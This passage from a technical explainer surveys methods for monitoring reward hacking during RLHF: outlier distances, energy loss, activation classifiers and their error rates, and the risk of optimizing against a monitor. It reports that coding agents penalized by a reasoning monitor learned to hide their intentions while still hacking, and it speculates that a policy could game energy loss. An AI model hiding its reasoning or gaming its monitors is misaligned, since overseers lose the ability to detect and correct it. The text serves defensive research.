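A policy that hasn't changed should therefore have about 1% of its answers flagged, so only the excess over 1% is informative. But this baseline depends on a good estimate of the spread. *InfoRM* worked best with 128 dimensions. With that many dimensions and the spread estimated from only 500 answers, more than half of new, ordinary answers would be flagged, even if the answers were exactly normally distributed. With 10,000 answers, the rate would be close to 1%. A developer can check the baseline by computing the measure on fresh answers from the starting model.

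Energy loss is cheaper, because it needs only the policy's own hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define it for the final layer as:

$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values in the input hidden state minus the same sum for the output hidden state, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 1), the energy loss is 6 − 3 = 3. Energy loss rose during PPO training in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on both conversations and summaries. It rose more for answers that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking than for other answers, and people agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time.

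Energy loss rises throughout training, so a rise alone doesn't indicate hacking. A developer would have to know how large an increase is excessive for a given model, which requires some labelled examples of hacking. The theoretical support is also limited. The paper proves that below a certain threshold, more energy loss lowers an upper bound on the information a response shares with its prompt. But the shared information can stay the same when the bound falls, and beyond the threshold the bound rises again. The measured link between high energy loss and answers that depend less on the conversation is better evidence.

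The most direct method is to train a classifier to recognize hacking from a model's activations. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders to represent the activations as a few active features, then trained a simple classifier on those features to tell the two versions apart. For each answer, they averaged the classifier's probabilities over tokens and over the last four layers, and counted an average of at least 0.5 as hacking.

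They then tested the monitor on unseen versions, in which 5% to 90% of the training data were hacking examples. The table shows F1 scores against GPT-4o's labels. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks the monitor catches, and a perfect score is 1.

| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
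| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The perfect scores at 0% suggest that false alarms were rare on ordinary models, but the classifier was trained on activations from those same models. Elsewhere, F1 doesn't separate false alarms from missed hacks. A score of 0.76 could mean that the monitor caught every hack but 39% of its alarms were false, or that it missed many hacks but raised few false alarms.

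A monitor's false positive rate matters because hacking is rare early in a run. Suppose 2% of answers are hacks, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest answers. Only about 27% of its alarms would be correct. A developer could still track the total number of alarms over time, but could not use them to label individual answers.

Wilhelm and colleagues also found that during chains of reasoning, the signal was strongest early in Llama's answers and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that reads only the first part of an answer would work better for some models than for others. The study used one benchmark and models that had been taught to hack from examples. A policy that discovers a new exploit during reinforcement learning may have different activations.

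### When a monitor becomes a target

Any number that influences which model a developer keeps is under some optimization pressure. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints with the same true win rate of 60%, and the developer measures each on 500 prompts and keeps the best. If the errors are independent, the winner's measured win rate averages 64%. With 16 training settings there are 320 candidates, and the winner's measured win rate averages about 66%. If every checkpoint is measured on the same prompts, the errors are partly shared and the exaggeration is smaller, but the developer still keeps the checkpoint whose answers happen to suit those prompts.

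This kind of selection mostly inflates the reported number. Putting the monitor into the training reward is much riskier, because the optimizer adjusts the policy thousands of times in whatever direction improves the signal. Wang and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues used a language model to monitor coding agents' reasoning, and that it detected reward hacking better than a monitor given only their actions. When Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the training objective, the models learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning and kept hacking.

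Penalties don't always end this way. Miao and colleagues turned energy loss into a penalty, called EPPO, by subtracting from each reward an amount proportional to the change in energy loss from the starting model:

$$\hat{r} = r - \eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{start}} - \Delta E_{\text{policy}}\big|$$

The energy loss stayed low, which shows only that the penalty worked. As independent evidence, GPT-4 found far fewer hacked answers. In comparisons on the AlpacaFarm test prompts with Llama3-8B, GPT-4 also preferred EPPO's answers to those of PPO with a KL penalty 51% of the time, and preferred PPO's 20% of the time. For these models and this amount of training, keeping the energy loss low seems to have reduced reward hacking.

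The difference may depend on how easily a policy can change the signal without changing what it does. Reasoning text is easy to change this way. Energy loss might be too, because many language models rescale the last hidden state before choosing a token. If the software measures the state before that step, the policy could enlarge it, and so lower its energy loss, without changing its answers. Nothing suggests that this happened in the EPPO runs, but longer training would allow more time for it to happen.

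In either case, the penalized signal is no longer evidence that the training worked. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), for example, penalize the Mahalanobis distance during training and also propose a measure of hacking based on the same distance. A low outlier share after such training is expected whether or not the answers are good. Developers have to evaluate the method with measurements that the training didn't penalize, such as the paper's win rates.

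A few practices limit the damage:

- Use separate prompts to choose a checkpoint and to report its quality, and run the second set only once. If the result is disappointing and leads to another round of tuning, those prompts have become part of the selection and need replacing.
- Write down the stopping rule, the measurements that count and the smallest difference that matters before training starts. In the invented log, a developer without a rule could have found a reason to keep any checkpoint after step 100.
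- When several checkpoints are statistically tied, keep the earliest. The choice then depends less on noise and the policy has moved less.
- Keep at least one good measurement out of the reward, the penalties and the routine selection. A reward model from another source can play this part until someone starts tuning against it.
- Record how many checkpoints and settings were compared, so that others can judge how much of a lead could be luck.

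The most important exception to a fixed rule is that human readers need the authority to block a checkpoint even when it does well on every metric, as the GPT-4o update showed. Readers can also stop noticing problems, particularly if the same few people approve every checkpoint and get used to the policy's style. Bringing in new readers and mixing in unlabeled answers from the starting model make changes easier to notice.
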